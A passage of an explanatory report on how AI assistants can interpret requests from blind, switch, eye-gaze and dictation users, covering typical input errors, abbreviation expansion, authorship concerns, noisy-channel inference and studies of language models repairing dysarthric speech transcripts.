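| A slip in contracted braille | Can I bring my own towel? (meant: Do I bring my own towel?) | Plausible only |
| References by name, order or keyboard position | What does the button after Search do? | Documented in users' questions and interviews |

Screen readers announce what each part of a page is. The 14 blind users interviewed in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) described hearing "heading level 2", "link" and "button" mixed in with the text they were trying to follow. These words are normally only in the speech, so ordinary copying from the page should leave them out. They could still reach an assistant if someone copies a log of the screen reader's speech or types out what they heard. One participant described hearing "link here, link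 more" on a page with vaguely named links. An assistant that receives a phrase like that should consider whether "link" is a label before looking for a page called "link here".

People are more likely to paste more than they intended. Eight participants in Kodandaram and colleagues' study copied or noted down instructions from web forums to keep them in one place. Forum replies often repeat earlier posts in full, and participants struggled to hear where the repeated text ended and the new text began. The extra text could easily end up in a request to an assistant, though the interviews do not show how often it does.

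**Screen reader speech in the microphone.** One of Gaines and Vertanen's participants complained that dictation picked up other people's voices. It could also pick up a screen reader speaking through a phone's loudspeaker. Headphones would prevent this, and software can silence the screen reader while the person dictates. Some participants wore earbuds nearly all the time they were writing, while others used them rarely or never.

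Some people type braille on a touchscreen by tapping several dots at once. In contracted braille, a single character can stand for a whole word. The letter "d" on its own means "do", "c" means "can", and the two differ by one dot. Someone who misses that dot could turn "Do I bring my own towel?" into "Can I bring my own towel?", which is just as fluent but asks a different question.

This example follows from the rules of braille, but the evidence on real errors is less specific. In earlier tests of touchscreen braille keyboards reviewed by Gaines and Vertanen, expert braille typists had an error rate of 14.5% on one keyboard, compared with 5.3% on a physical braille keyboard. Users of another touchscreen system left errors in less than 0.3% of their text. These figures don't show how many errors involved contractions. Only two of the 12 adults in the interviews currently used Apple's braille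 input, so this is probably a rare source of errors overall.

**References without visual position.** Someone using a screen reader hears a button's name and its place in a sequence but may never learn its colour or position, so they may not call it "the green button at the top right" as a sighted person might. A participant in Kodandaram and colleagues' study said they needed "the exact name of the button or the shortcut" to follow an instruction.

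Blind users' questions show a similar pattern. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Struggle to Success*, recorded questions from 12 blind people working in Word and Excel. One asked, "How to insert a column before this one?" Others named a spreadsheet cell, a keyboard shortcut or a dialog. "This one" refers to the item with keyboard focus, which will respond to the next key press. An assistant that receives only the text of the question cannot tell which column that is. Sighted people use such wording too, so it is weak evidence that the person asking is blind.

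The name a screen reader speaks may differ from what appears on the screen, which can also cause confusion. In a demonstration of their system, Chen and colleagues describe a blind student who wants a left-aligned page number in Word. The student hears only "page number 1", "page number 2" and "page number 3", with no mention of alignment. A student who asks an assistant about "page number 1" might mean a style in the menu rather than the first page.

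### What blind users tell an assistant

Most research on blind people and AI assistants is about how blind users describe what they want rather than errors in their text. It is useful here because an assistant's wrong guess does more harm when the user cannot easily check the result.

*Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 screen reader users working with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and edits code. Participants completed a programming task, used Copilot in their own work for two weeks and then described their experience.

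When participants kept their requests short, Copilot sometimes filled the gaps with wrong assumptions. One person asked it to check code for errors, and it suggested changing calculation rules that, according to the documentation, had to stay the same. For another, it could import data by row or by column, and it chose the wrong one without mentioning the choice. The code ran without errors, and the participant found the mistake only by reviewing the code carefully.

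Sighted programmers leave out details too, and the study had no sighted group for comparison. But when Copilot guesses a missing detail wrong, the mistake takes more work to find with a screen reader. Participants spent an average of 11.7 minutes of the task reviewing Copilot's output, more than on any other activity. One participant relied on a success message and didn't read an error in another window.

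Some participants responded by writing much more detailed requests, spending an average of 7.5 minutes preparing and writing about eight prompts. One learned to have Copilot confirm what was needed before changing anything, with instructions such as "do not modify the code yet".

The study also documents a problem that more detail would not solve. One participant pressed a shortcut by accident and typed text meant for Copilot into an open file. Nearly all participants had trouble with the arrow keys in the message box, because the keys replaced the current text with an earlier prompt instead of moving between lines, often without the person realising. The researchers do not report anyone sending an old prompt by mistake, but it could happen. If a request repeats one from ten minutes ago, an assistant has some reason to check before doing the work again.

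Seven of the 14 people Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed were frustrated at having to state their screen reader, its version, their operating system and their browser in each new conversation. One said that if they forgot to mention Windows, they got instructions for a Mac. Eleven struggled to find the right wording for a question, because small changes could produce very different answers.

Remembering these details would help only if the assistant applied them to the right task. Six participants had seen material from an earlier conversation turn up in an unrelated answer. One asked about JAWS, a screen reader for Windows, and got steps for VoiceOver, apparently because they had previously asked about their iPhone. That participant went through the menus repeatedly before realising the instructions were for a different device.

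An assistant can fail to take a screen reader into account even after the person has clearly explained their situation. Participants who had told an assistant that they were blind still sometimes received instructions such as "click the green button".

### Giving the assistant more context

AskEase, the system that Chen and colleagues built for their 2026 study, tries to spare people these explanations. It is an add-on for NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, so it avoids the problem that a website cannot tell whether someone is using a screen reader. When the user asks a question, AskEase sends a language model several things along with it:

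- a screenshot with a red border around the item that has keyboard focus
- the name and version of the program, and the name and type of the focused item
- relevant passages from the software's documentation
- the earlier conversation

If the user gets stuck on a step, they can press a shortcut to ask for help without typing. AskEase then also sends a record of the keys they pressed and what the screen reader said. The model can use this to work out whether the user pressed the wrong key, or pressed the right one and nothing happened. This is one documented way for words like "heading" and "button" to reach a model, though AskEase labels them as context and keeps them separate from the user's message.

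In the trial, the 12 participants each attempted two unfamiliar tasks with AskEase and two with their usual tools, such as search engines and chat assistants. They completed an average of 1.5 tasks with AskEase and 0.5 with the other tools. Only two people told their usual tools that they used a screen reader or asked for non-visual instructions. Another forgot to name the program they were using and got instructions for three or four different text editors. Automatic context would have included both the screen reader and the program name.

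The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from understanding requests better, because AskEase also gave shorter answers, described keyboard steps and let people review them without leaving their document. In a separate test, two of the researchers followed its instructions on 45 tasks with the display off. They completed 18 after one question and 25 more after asking for further help, which included the record of keys and speech. Some of those extra successes may have come from having another try.

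Context did not prevent every misreading. One participant had a column of ID numbers in Excel and wanted to add leading zeros so that each had seven digits. They called the column "rows" and asked how to make all the numbers "start with 0". AskEase interpreted this as adding a single zero to each number. The model was instructed to ask when a request was ambiguous, and it had a screenshot of the spreadsheet, but it answered without asking. A question about how many digits the numbers should have would have resolved the ambiguity.

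## Why switch and eye-gaze users write so little

People who type with a switch or their eyes can spend several seconds on each letter, so they have a strong reason to write "physio tue to thu not am" instead of a full sentence. The way they select letters also causes many of the mistakes in their messages.

### Selecting a letter with one switch

The usual method for a single switch, highlighting the rows of a grid and then the items in the chosen row, is called row-column scanning. Simpson, Mankowski and Koester (2011), in *Modeling One-Switch Row-Column Scanning with Errors and Error Correction Methods*, use this grid, which puts common letters near the top left:

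| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | space | E | A | N | D | W | V |
| Row 2 | T | O | S | L | F | K | |
| Row 3 | I | H | C | G | J | | |
| Row 4 | R | U | Y | X | | | |
| Row 5 | M | P | Q | | | | |
| Row 6 | B | Z | backspace | | | | |

Someone who wants to write "not" goes through these steps:

1. The software highlights row 1, and the person presses the switch.
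2. It highlights the space, E, A and N in turn, and the person presses on N.
3. The scan returns to the top. The person waits for row 2, presses, and presses again when the highlight reaches O.
4. The scan returns to the top once more. The person selects row 2 again and then T, its first item.

Writing "not" with a switch takes six presses and 12 highlights. At 1.54 seconds per highlight, the speed Simpson and colleagues assumed in their simulations, that takes about 18 seconds if nothing goes wrong.

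Some people type more slowly than they need to because of their settings. If someone can manage one-second steps but their software is set to two seconds, they will type at half their possible speed. Simpson and colleagues say that many people keep the default settings because finding better ones by trial and error could take a full day.

### How scanning goes wrong

If the person presses slightly too late, they get the next item. On this grid, "hot" can become "cot" because C follows H. A late press can also select the wrong row. Someone aiming for N might get row 2 instead of row 1, not notice, and press on the fourth item as planned, which turns "not" into "lot".

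If the person misses a press, they only have to wait for the highlight to return to that row. The wait is the time per highlight multiplied by the number of rows, or about nine seconds here. The assistant can't detect this delay from the message.

According to *Autonomic responses to correct outcomes and interaction errors during single-switch scanning*, each unintended switch press restarts the scan, so a person who often presses by accident may be unable to reach items late in the sequence.

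A double press has different effects in different software. On the grid above, the first press selects a row and the second immediately selects its first item, so someone who wants O may get T. In software that resumes scanning from the item just selected, an extra press can repeat a letter and turn "tue" into "ttue". *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch-scan spelling* describes a system that ignored further clicks for one second after each selection. The participant clicked by attempting to grasp, and a single attempt could otherwise have counted several times.

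Errors are common. Simpson and colleagues cite research in which up to 63% of selections involved an error. That figure includes missed presses, and people correct some of their mistakes, so it doesn't measure the share of wrong letters in a finished message.

Slowing the scan makes it easier to press at the right time, but it also slows typing. The Nomon keyboard doesn't rely on one well-timed press. Each item has a small rotating clock beside it, and the person presses when the hand of their chosen clock reaches noon. The software learns how early or late they tend to press and often waits for a second press before choosing. In *A Performance Evaluation of Nomon* (2022), Bonaker, Vertanen and colleagues found that participants typed 15% faster with Nomon than with row-column scanning. Those participants did not normally use switches. They used a webcam-based switch that imitated slower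 reactions, and only one person with a motor impairment tried the system.

### Wrong words that stay in

All 16 commercial scanning products that Simpson and colleagues list can predict words. Prediction saves many presses, but a mistimed press can insert a whole wrong word. In an example from Bonaker and colleagues' own scanning keyboard, after someone types "a", the top row shows "and", "all", "any", "as", "an" and "anything" in that order. A person who presses late on "any" gets "as".

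Deleting a wrong word may take more time than it's worth. On the grid above, backspace is the ninth highlight, so each deletion takes about 14 seconds. Removing a five-letter word and the space after it would take almost a minute and a half, before the person starts on the right word. Bonaker and colleagues' keyboard has an undo key that removes the latest selection, but it helps less if the person notices the mistake several words later.

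It is unclear how often switch users leave wrong predictions in their messages, but they face a similar choice with the phrases that many AAC devices can store for reuse. *'What I Think about When I Type about Talking'* (Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson, 2025) explains that people often find it very hard to change one word in a stored phrase, so they must either use the phrase because it is "good enough" or write it again from scratch. An assistant might therefore receive "Please book my usual taxi for Tuesday" followed by "thu", a correction like those that some blind people send.

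These errors differ from ordinary keyboard slips. A typist who misses the O in "not" may hit the key beside it and write "nit", or type two letters in the wrong order and write "nto". A scanning error follows the layout of the grid, so the same word becomes "lot" or "nst". Grids vary, and some are alphabetical, so an assistant that doesn't know the layout can't infer the intended letter from the wrong one with much confidence. It has to rely mainly on the rest of the message.

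### Typing with the eyes

In eye-gaze typing, the person usually selects a key on an on-screen keyboard by looking at it for a set time. This needs no hand movement, but it is slow and tires the eyes. In tests by Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024), one man with ALS took an average of 3.5 to 5 seconds between key presses (*Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*).

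Eye-gaze errors are more like keyboard slips because a slightly inaccurate gaze selects a nearby key. These errors can be frequent if the tracker is poorly calibrated. An assistant should therefore expect different mistakes from eye-gaze and switch users, even though both tend to write short messages.

### What a polite request costs

Waller and colleagues put switch scanning at around 1.7 words a minute. People who type with one finger or by eye gaze typically write 8 to 10 words a minute, and people speak at 120 to 185. The table applies these rates to two ways of making the same request.

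| Method | "Could you please move my physio appointment from Tuesday to Thursday? Thanks." (12 words) | "Move physio to Thursday" (4 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 4 to 6 seconds | 1 to 2 seconds |
| One finger or eye gaze | 72 to 90 seconds | 24 to 30 seconds |
| Switch scanning | About 7 minutes | About 2 minutes 20 seconds |

The switch user needs 2 minutes 20 seconds just to write "could you please" and "thanks". Leaving them out is a sensible way to save effort, and an assistant can infer very little from it about the person's mood. The same goes for missing capitals and commas, since each can require another selection. Answering a question is slow too, and even a three-word reply takes almost two minutes.

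*Text Entry Rate Of Access Interfaces Used By People With Physical Impairments*, a review of 39 studies, also found an average of 1.7 words a minute for scanning, but individuals vary a lot. Bonaker and colleagues cite a range of 0.3 to 2.9, and at 0.3 the four-word command would take more than 13 minutes. Simpson and colleagues say a very fast user may reach 8 words a minute. The review's average for speech recognition was 15.4, which helps explain why people with physical impairments may choose to dictate even if the software makes mistakes.

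*Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (Gaines and Vertanen, 2025) says that AAC users' communications are often shorter and more isolated because they type slowly. It adds that real AAC messages are hard to obtain, partly because of privacy, so researchers often have to use imitations. It is therefore hard to say how short a typical request to an assistant would be.

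Waller and colleagues note that a pause of more than three seconds in conversation creates an awkward silence. An assistant can wait indefinitely, so someone might use the extra time to write more carefully. But each letter still takes the same effort, so they have good reason to keep the message short.

A long message is also weak evidence of great effort. The user may have selected a stored phrase in a few presses, or chosen a sentence that a language model wrote from a few letters.

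### Expanding a message from its first letters

In abbreviation expansion, software turns a shortened message into full text. In an extreme version, the user types only the first letter of each word. To say "I saw him play in the bedroom", they type "ishpitb", which is seven characters instead of 29.

*Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested how well a Google language model could do this. The software gave the model the letters and the previous line of the conversation, and the model generated 128 possible continuations. The software discarded any that did not match the letters, then listed the five most frequent.

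For replies to the first line of a conversation, the five options included the exact intended phrase 48 to 77% of the time, depending on the dialogue collection. Without the previous line, accuracy fell by about half. The test used written dialogues and film scripts, so it could not measure how well people with disabilities could use the method.

Accuracy on one collection fell from 74% to 45% when the researchers simulated inaccurate eye-gaze typing, with about 13% of characters wrong. Training the model on similar errors raised it to 61%. A wrong letter matters more here than in ordinary text because each letter stands for a whole word.

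Even when the letters were correct, the model sometimes replaced an uncommon name with a more common one, much as dictation software does. It also made small errors, such as "yes" for "yeah".

Negation needs special care. In this first system, the user typed "ct" for "can't", so the model could distinguish it from "can". Cai and colleagues later simplified the rule to make it easier to learn, and "can't" became "c". "I can't do mornings" and "I can do mornings" are then both abbreviated "icdm". The user can still choose between them if both appear on the screen, but the letters no longer show which one they meant.

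### SpeakFaster

The simplified rule was part of SpeakFaster, the system in Cai and colleagues' 2024 study. Its users also start by typing first letters, and it suggests five phrases. If none is right, they can spell out more of one word to give the model another clue. If only one word in a suggestion is wrong, they can select it and see alternatives that start with the same letter. They can also type the whole phrase, so they can write any message.

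In a simulation with an ideal user, Cai and colleagues found that SpeakFaster saved 65.7% of keystrokes, compared with 48.2% for a conventional predictive keyboard. Venugopalan and Cai (2024), in *SpeakFaster*, describe the gain as 57% fewer motor actions, but by these figures SpeakFaster needed only about a third fewer keystrokes than the predictive keyboard.

Two men with ALS also used the system, and their typing speeds rose by about 60% and 29%. In a laboratory test after about four hours of practice, the first man's average speed rose from 4.05 to 6.54 words a minute when he entered text from a script. When he wrote his own replies, it rose from 4.37 to 6.38, but this gain was not statistically significant. The second man averaged 10.4 words a minute on 27 unscripted phrases, compared with 8.1 in his daily life. That comparison is less reliable because the test conversations may have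 been easier than his ordinary ones.

With the suggestions, nineteen people without disabilities who typed by hand on a phone were 13% faster on average when typing scripted text but 10% slower when writing their own. Reading the suggestions took them several times as long as pressing a key, which cancelled out much of the time saved. The first man with ALS took around 13 to 21 seconds on average to choose a phrase, but avoiding even a few of his slow key presses made up for it.

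Switch users might gain even more, since each letter takes them longer. Cai and colleagues expect the method to reduce the number of selections in scanning, but neither man used a switch. Scanning through five long suggestions could use up some of the time saved.

### Newer systems

Expansion has probably improved since SpeakFaster, though differences between the tests make it hard to say by how much. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (Lacosse, Tano and McNamee, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on abbreviated sentences together with details of the speaker's situation, including their goal, emotion and the objects around them. For artificially generated sentences, the right meaning was among the five suggestions up to 88% of the time. For opening lines that people had written about photographs, the best result was 73%, about twice as high as without context.

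The 88% figure is not directly comparable with the 77% from 2022, because Cai and colleagues required the exact words, whereas Lacosse and colleagues had another language model judge whether the meaning was the same. Lacosse and colleagues also left ten common words unabbreviated, including "not", which makes the task easier and protects many negations. No AAC users took part.

Lacosse and colleagues illustrate why context matters with the initials "hwtgoap", which could mean "he wanted to go out and play" or "how we think governs our actual perception". Both sentences are fluent, so a model can't use fluency to choose between them.

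Other researchers have used language models to speed up selection itself:

- **Predicting letters.** Gaines and Vertanen (2025) compared language models with an older kind of model designed for AAC. On average, the older model's uncertainty about the next letter was equivalent to choosing between 2.55 equally likely letters. The best language model reduced this to 2.20. Better predictions could help systems such as Nomon that need several presses to settle on a letter.
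- **Typing by blinking.** *Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities* describes a system that lets people choose letters by blinking and uses a language model to speed up typing and correct the text. Ten participants typed 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast as with three other methods. The test covered only four patient needs, such as feeling hot or wanting to change position, so it tells us little about more complicated requests.

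An assistant that receives "physio tue to thu not am" also has to expand it. The message contains far more information than first letters alone, so it should be easier to interpret. But the high accuracy figures for first-letter systems depend on letting the user choose from five options, while an assistant usually settles on one interpretation without showing the alternatives. It may also lack context, because the first request in a new conversation has no earlier messages before it.

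### Who is the author?

Many AAC users want help with writing but don't want software to speak for them. In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) had 12 AAC users try a language model's suggestions for extending short replies, answering questions about their lives and asking for help. Participants thought generated phrases could save them time and physical and mental effort. They also felt it was important for the phrases to reflect their own style and preferences.

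Waller, who sometimes uses AAC herself, says a generic suggestion can be fluent and still be a sentence she would never write. She prefers GenieTalk, a prototype she helped develop, because it suggests only sentences she has typed before and lets her reuse part of one. With it, she felt she was "communicating with my voice, not with someone else's text". Another AAC user told her that he would want to keep his unusual grammar because it is part of how he communicates. A language model that corrected it would make his message sound less like him.

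Training a model on someone's own messages doesn't fully solve the problem. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2025) describes how its lead author, a full-time AAC user, collected seven months of his own messages, trained a model on them and used its suggestions for three months. The model reproduced his multicultural way of speaking well in daily conversation. But he had avoided swearing and certain jokes while he knew the system was recording him, and he removed other expressions before training, so the model's suggestions were tamer than his own speech. It also sometimes suggested private details in the wrong setting. He types on a full on-screen keyboard, so someone using a switch might accept different compromises.

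The case for completing people's words is strongest when time is short. Weinberg and colleagues report that in their earlier study, *Why So Serious?* (2024), some AAC users would give up a degree of authorship to get a comment out in time, while others worried about authenticity. A joke that arrives two minutes late may be worse than one told on time in slightly different words. But *Why So Serious?* also raises the concern that relying heavily on suggestions may make people less likely to say anything unpredictable.

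Being able to reject or edit generated text protects users less when editing is slow. Weinberg and colleagues point out that rejecting or changing a suggestion often takes disproportionate effort for people with limited physical input. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that people may accept longer predictions as they get tired. Accepting a sentence is therefore only moderate evidence that it says exactly what the user meant.

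People sometimes want others to finish their sentences. Waller and colleagues say that some AAC users prefer a skilled human partner to an electronic device, even though the partner occasionally misinterprets them. Frisch and colleagues suggest that some may welcome word suggestions from a familiar partner if they keep the final decision. The main disagreement is therefore about how much control the person keeps, and whether they can check the result easily enough to use that control.

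When an assistant expands a person's shorthand, it matters a great deal who will read the result. If it expands "physio tue to thu not am" only to work out which appointment to move, the person loses little authorship because nobody reads the expanded version. Waller and colleagues make a related distinction between conversation and routine transactions such as ordering in a shop, where speed can matter more than personal expression.

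An email to the clinic is different because its reader will take the words as the person's own. "Can I move physio from Tuesday to Thursday? I can't do mornings" adds almost nothing to what the person wrote. An apology for the inconvenience or an invented reason would attribute to them something they didn't say. *Let's look before we leap*, a paper from the AAC app maker AssistiveWare, reports that professionals worry about language models altering or inventing content in this way. AAC users also worry that others will unfairly doubt that their words are their own.

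A short draft is easier to correct. If the assistant adds an unwanted apology to an email, a switch user may have to spend several minutes removing it or send a message that doesn't sound like them.

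## Inferring the intended message

An assistant that receives "I can do mornings" or "physio tue to thu not am" has to infer what the person meant. It can use what people are likely to want and how dictation or switch access tends to change their words. Charitable interpretation means reading a message as what the person most plausibly meant, given how they produced it.

The noisy-channel account, which psychologists use to explain how people understand imperfect speech and writing, combines both kinds of knowledge in one formula:

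P(meant | received) ∝ P(meant) × P(received | meant)

- **P(meant | received)** is the probability that the person meant a particular message, given the text that arrived.
- **P(meant)**, the prior, is how likely the person was to mean that message before anyone saw the text. It depends on the conversation, the task and what the assistant knows about the person.
- **P(received | meant)**, the channel term, is how likely the input channel was to produce this text if the person did mean that message.

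The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each candidate message is the product of its two terms, divided by the sum of those products across all candidates.

### A worked example

Suppose a recipe assistant receives "I can eat nuts". The numbers here are illustrative. People seldom tell a recipe assistant that they can eat nuts, but many say that they can't, so let "can't" have a prior of 0.9 and "can" 0.1. Suppose also that the dictation software turns "can't" into "can" 3% of the time and never does the reverse.

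For "can't", the product is 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027. For "can", it is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The chance that the person meant "can't" is therefore 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.1), or about 21%. Other channels give other answers:

| Channel | How often "can't" becomes "can" | Chance that the person meant "can't" |
|---|---|---|
| Careful typing | 0.1% | About 1% |
| Fairly accurate dictation | 3% | About 21% |
| Inaccurate dictation | 15% | About 57% |

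An assistant should read the same four words differently depending on the input channel. With these priors, "can't" is the more likely reading if the software loses it more than about 11% of the time. What the assistant should do about a 21% chance of a nut allergy also depends on how much harm a mistake would cause.

The prior probability of each message matters just as much. If the assistant had just asked "Can you eat nuts?", both answers might be equally likely beforehand. The chance that the person meant "can't" would then be only 13%, even with the inaccurate dictation.

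First-letter abbreviation is an extreme case because "can" and "can't" both shorten to "c". The letter gives no evidence about which word the user meant, so the probability of "can't" stays at its prior value of 90%.

### Evidence from human readers

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested the account with implausible sentences such as "The oven cleaned the grandmother". They then asked whether someone or something had cleaned the grandmother. "Yes" meant that the reader had taken the sentence literally, and "no" that they had assumed a mistake. The results matched four predictions:

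- **Fewer changes are more believable.** When one change would make a sentence sensible, readers kept the literal meaning about 50% of the time, according to MIT News. When it took two, as in "Onto the cat jumped a table", they kept it about 97% of the time.
- **Missing words are more believable than extra ones.** A channel can drop only the words that are there, but it could add any word in the language, so any particular addition is less likely.
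- **Errors elsewhere make people suspicious.** Readers who had seen more mistakes in other sentences were readier to give up the literal meaning.
- **Strangeness elsewhere makes people literal.** Readers who had seen more implausible sentences were readier to believe that the writer meant the next one.

Readers also adjust to the kind of mistake a speaker makes. In *Comprehenders Model the Nature of Noise in the Environment*, Ryskin, Futrell and colleagues told 293 people, and then another 880, that they were reading transcripts of someone's speech. The participants retyped each sentence and fixed anything the speaker had not intended. For some, 20 of the 95 sentences were obviously missing words ("in the nick time"). Others saw extra or swapped words ("in the time of nick").

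The test sentences included "The bat swung the player", which could be missing words ("The bat was swung by the player") or have its two nouns swapped ("The player swung the bat"). People who had seen swapped words swapped more words back than people who had seen a mixture of errors. People who had seen missing words added more words than the mixed group, but this difference was clear only in the larger experiment. The evidence on extra words was weak, perhaps because readers rarely suspected that a sentence contained any.

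After a user corrects two missing negations, an assistant should check more carefully for others, but it has much less reason to start doubting every name and date.

The size of an error is a poor guide to how likely it is. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, had 219 people correct sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed". Adding one letter to make "gifts" would fix it, but people more often changed "are" to "is", which fits the fact that speakers make errors on the verb more often than on the noun. Similarly, "lot" and "nut" each differ from "not" by one letter. On the scanning grid described earlier, "lot" takes a press one row late and "nut" a press two rows late, so "lot" is the more likely error.

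Plausibility affected the corrections too. "The rug under the chairs are handmade" almost certainly refers to one rug, so the verb must be wrong. It is unclear whether people rely on plausibility too heavily. They seemed to when Qian and Levy estimated the prior from human ratings, but not when the estimate came from GPT-2, an early language model.

People sometimes mishear because they rely on what they expect a speaker to say. *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise* gives the example of "He buys the bar", which a listener in a noisy room may sensibly but wrongly guess was "He buys the car".

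Psychologists still disagree about how readers process implausible sentences. According to *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, some think that people understand these sentences correctly and make mistakes only when they answer questions about them. The formula is a sound way for an assistant to weigh the evidence whichever side is right.

### What an assistant can learn about the channel

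*A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) splits the channel term into how a person normally words a message and how reliably their text keeps to that wording. The distinction is useful for interpreting people who write very little. "Physio tue to thu not am" may be how a switch user always writes, in which case there is nothing to repair. If the same person sends "physio tue to thu lot am", "lot" is probably a mistake.

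An assistant has four main sources of evidence about the channel. The examples are invented.

| Evidence | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages | "sight not site" | This person's text contains sound-alike errors |
| The kind of error | "Tuesday scratch that Thursday" | The person is dictating, and "Thursday" replaces "Tuesday" |
| The user's own statement | "I use a switch so I keep it short" | Missing words are probably deliberate |
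| Data from the application | A second transcript with "can't" in place of "can" | The recogniser was unsure about this particular word |

An error in one message can change how the assistant should read another message that looks perfect, because the error may suggest that the user is dictating. Suppose that before reading "I can eat nuts", the assistant puts the chance that the user would say "can't" at 90% and the chance that they are dictating at 30%. If dictation turns "can't" into "can" 15% of the time and typing never does, the chance that they meant "can't" is about 29% before the assistant considers errors in other messages.

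Now suppose the same person had earlier sent "the doctor checked my site", meaning "sight", and that this kind of error is 20 times as likely in dictation as in typing. The chance that they are dictating rises to about 90%, and the chance that they meant "can't" to about 55%. These numbers are also illustrative, and real clues are often weaker, since many typists confuse "site" and "sight" too.

A user's direct statement about their input method is usually better evidence than a guess based on their mistakes. But many people switch between methods, so someone who said last month that they dictate may be typing today. Data from the application is the most specific evidence because it can identify which word is in doubt, but it seldom reaches the assistant.

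Language models can learn how far to trust a speaker, though not very consistently. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had three models follow instructions for building with coloured blocks. Some instructions left out a colour or a number, and the natural guess was to match the previous structure. This guess was always right for one imaginary speaker, Pia, but wrong for 8 of the 12 incomplete instructions from another, Lisa. After each attempt, the researchers showed the models what the speaker had wanted.

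When instructions were incomplete, GPT-5.1's confidence was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia on a four-point scale. The difference was 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. All three models stayed confident when either speaker gave complete instructions, so their lower confidence in Lisa was limited to incomplete ones. But they hardly used what they had learned when deciding whether to ask a question. Newer models may do better, but real users seldom tell an assistant after every message whether it understood them.

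### The Judge-Editor study

*Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of using a language model to repair transcripts of dysarthric speech. The study gave the model several candidate transcripts for each utterance.

The researchers first built a public dataset called SAP-Hypo5 from the Speech Accessibility Project's recordings. It has about 35,000 utterances, 2,647 of them for testing, and no speaker appears in both the training and test sets. Each utterance comes with a correct transcript and the recogniser's five highest-scoring guesses, called hypotheses. The recogniser was a version of Whisper with extra training on speech from people with Parkinson's disease.

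A language model then acts as a "Judge-Editor". It compares the five hypotheses, keeps the parts that match, and rewrites or combines the parts that differ. It is instructed not to invent anything, especially names and numbers. The method was tested without any training on the task (zero-shot) and again after a small amount of further training (fine-tuning) on SAP-Hypo5.

The table gives word error rates. The last two columns separate the utterances by whether the recogniser's top hypothesis was already perfect.

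| System | All 2,647 utterances | 1,080 already correct | 1,567 with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 13.63% | 0% | 21.98% |
| Zero-shot repair (Qwen2-7B) | 13.66% | 0.46% | 21.74% |
| Repair by a model trained on ordinary speech (Llama-2-7B) | 16.96% | 5.05% | 24.25% |
| Repair after fine-tuning (Qwen2-7B) | 11.78% | 0.32% | 18.79% |

Zero-shot repair fixed a few errors in the damaged transcripts but introduced about as many elsewhere, so it brought no overall improvement. Fine-tuning helped much more, and the three other fine-tuned models reached similar error rates, between 11.89% and 12.13%.

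Even the fine-tuned models added some errors to transcripts that had been correct, at rates from 0.32% (roughly one wrong word in 300) to 0.54%. That is low on average, but the assistant doesn't know in advance which transcripts are correct, and the wrong word could be a date or a "not".

A fine-tuned model that could only choose among the five hypotheses had an error rate of 13.25%, and one that could only edit the top hypothesis had 13.33%. Doing both, comparing the hypotheses and editing them, reduced the rate to 11.78%. An assistant that receives a single transcript is closer to the edit-only model, which is a good case for dictation tools to pass on their alternative transcripts.

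Zheng and colleagues also tested whether software could still interpret the 1,567 damaged utterances. It identified the general type of request 82.5% of the time before repair and up to 85.5% afterwards. Its score for details such as dates and places was much lower, rising from 52.2 to at most 59.8 out of 100. These figures are approximate because the reference answers came from running the same software on the correct transcripts. They still suggest that an assistant will often identify the type of request but get the details wrong.

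Word error rate can exaggerate the damage to a message's meaning. The model trained on ordinary speech made more word errors than the recogniser, yet its transcripts scored higher for meaning. In 37.1% of the correct transcripts it altered, the model expanded contractions, such as "can't" to "cannot", which counts as an error but would not mislead anyone.

All of these models are small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A leading assistant might do better without training, but the study can't show by how much.

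A stronger model would not solve severe dysarthria, where very little of the message may survive. *Re-Sonance* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to correct Whisper's transcripts of Mandarin speakers with dysarthria, ten at each level of severity. The word error rate fell from 21.58% to 13.74% for mild dysarthria and from 23.70% to 17.88% for moderate, but rose slightly for severe, from 83.77% to 84.40%.

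Under the formula, a transcript with almost no trace of what the person said fits thousands of possible messages about equally badly, so the model can rely only on the prior. It then writes something people often say, whether or not this person said it.

### Over-correction

Over-correction means changing a correctly received message into something the person did not mean, and it is easy to cause. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* found that language models simply told to correct transcripts often introduced more errors than they fixed. When one transcript read "where is the nist hotel", the model treated it as a question to itself and replied that it couldn't answer.

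They first ask the model whether the transcript contains an error. If the model finds none, the software leaves the text alone. Otherwise, the model has to find the wrong word, consider how it sounds, list similar-sounding alternatives and choose one that fits. A final check rejects the correction if the model skipped a step. In its best results with this method, GPT-4o cut errors by 9% to 21% on four collections of ordinary speech.

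One of their examples also shows how hard the first step is. The transcript reads "Because he wanted to bread a new generation of bakers", and the model changes "bread" to "breed". The sentence looks like the punchline of a joke, and the change removes the pun, although it is reasonable by both sound and meaning.

### Removing hesitations

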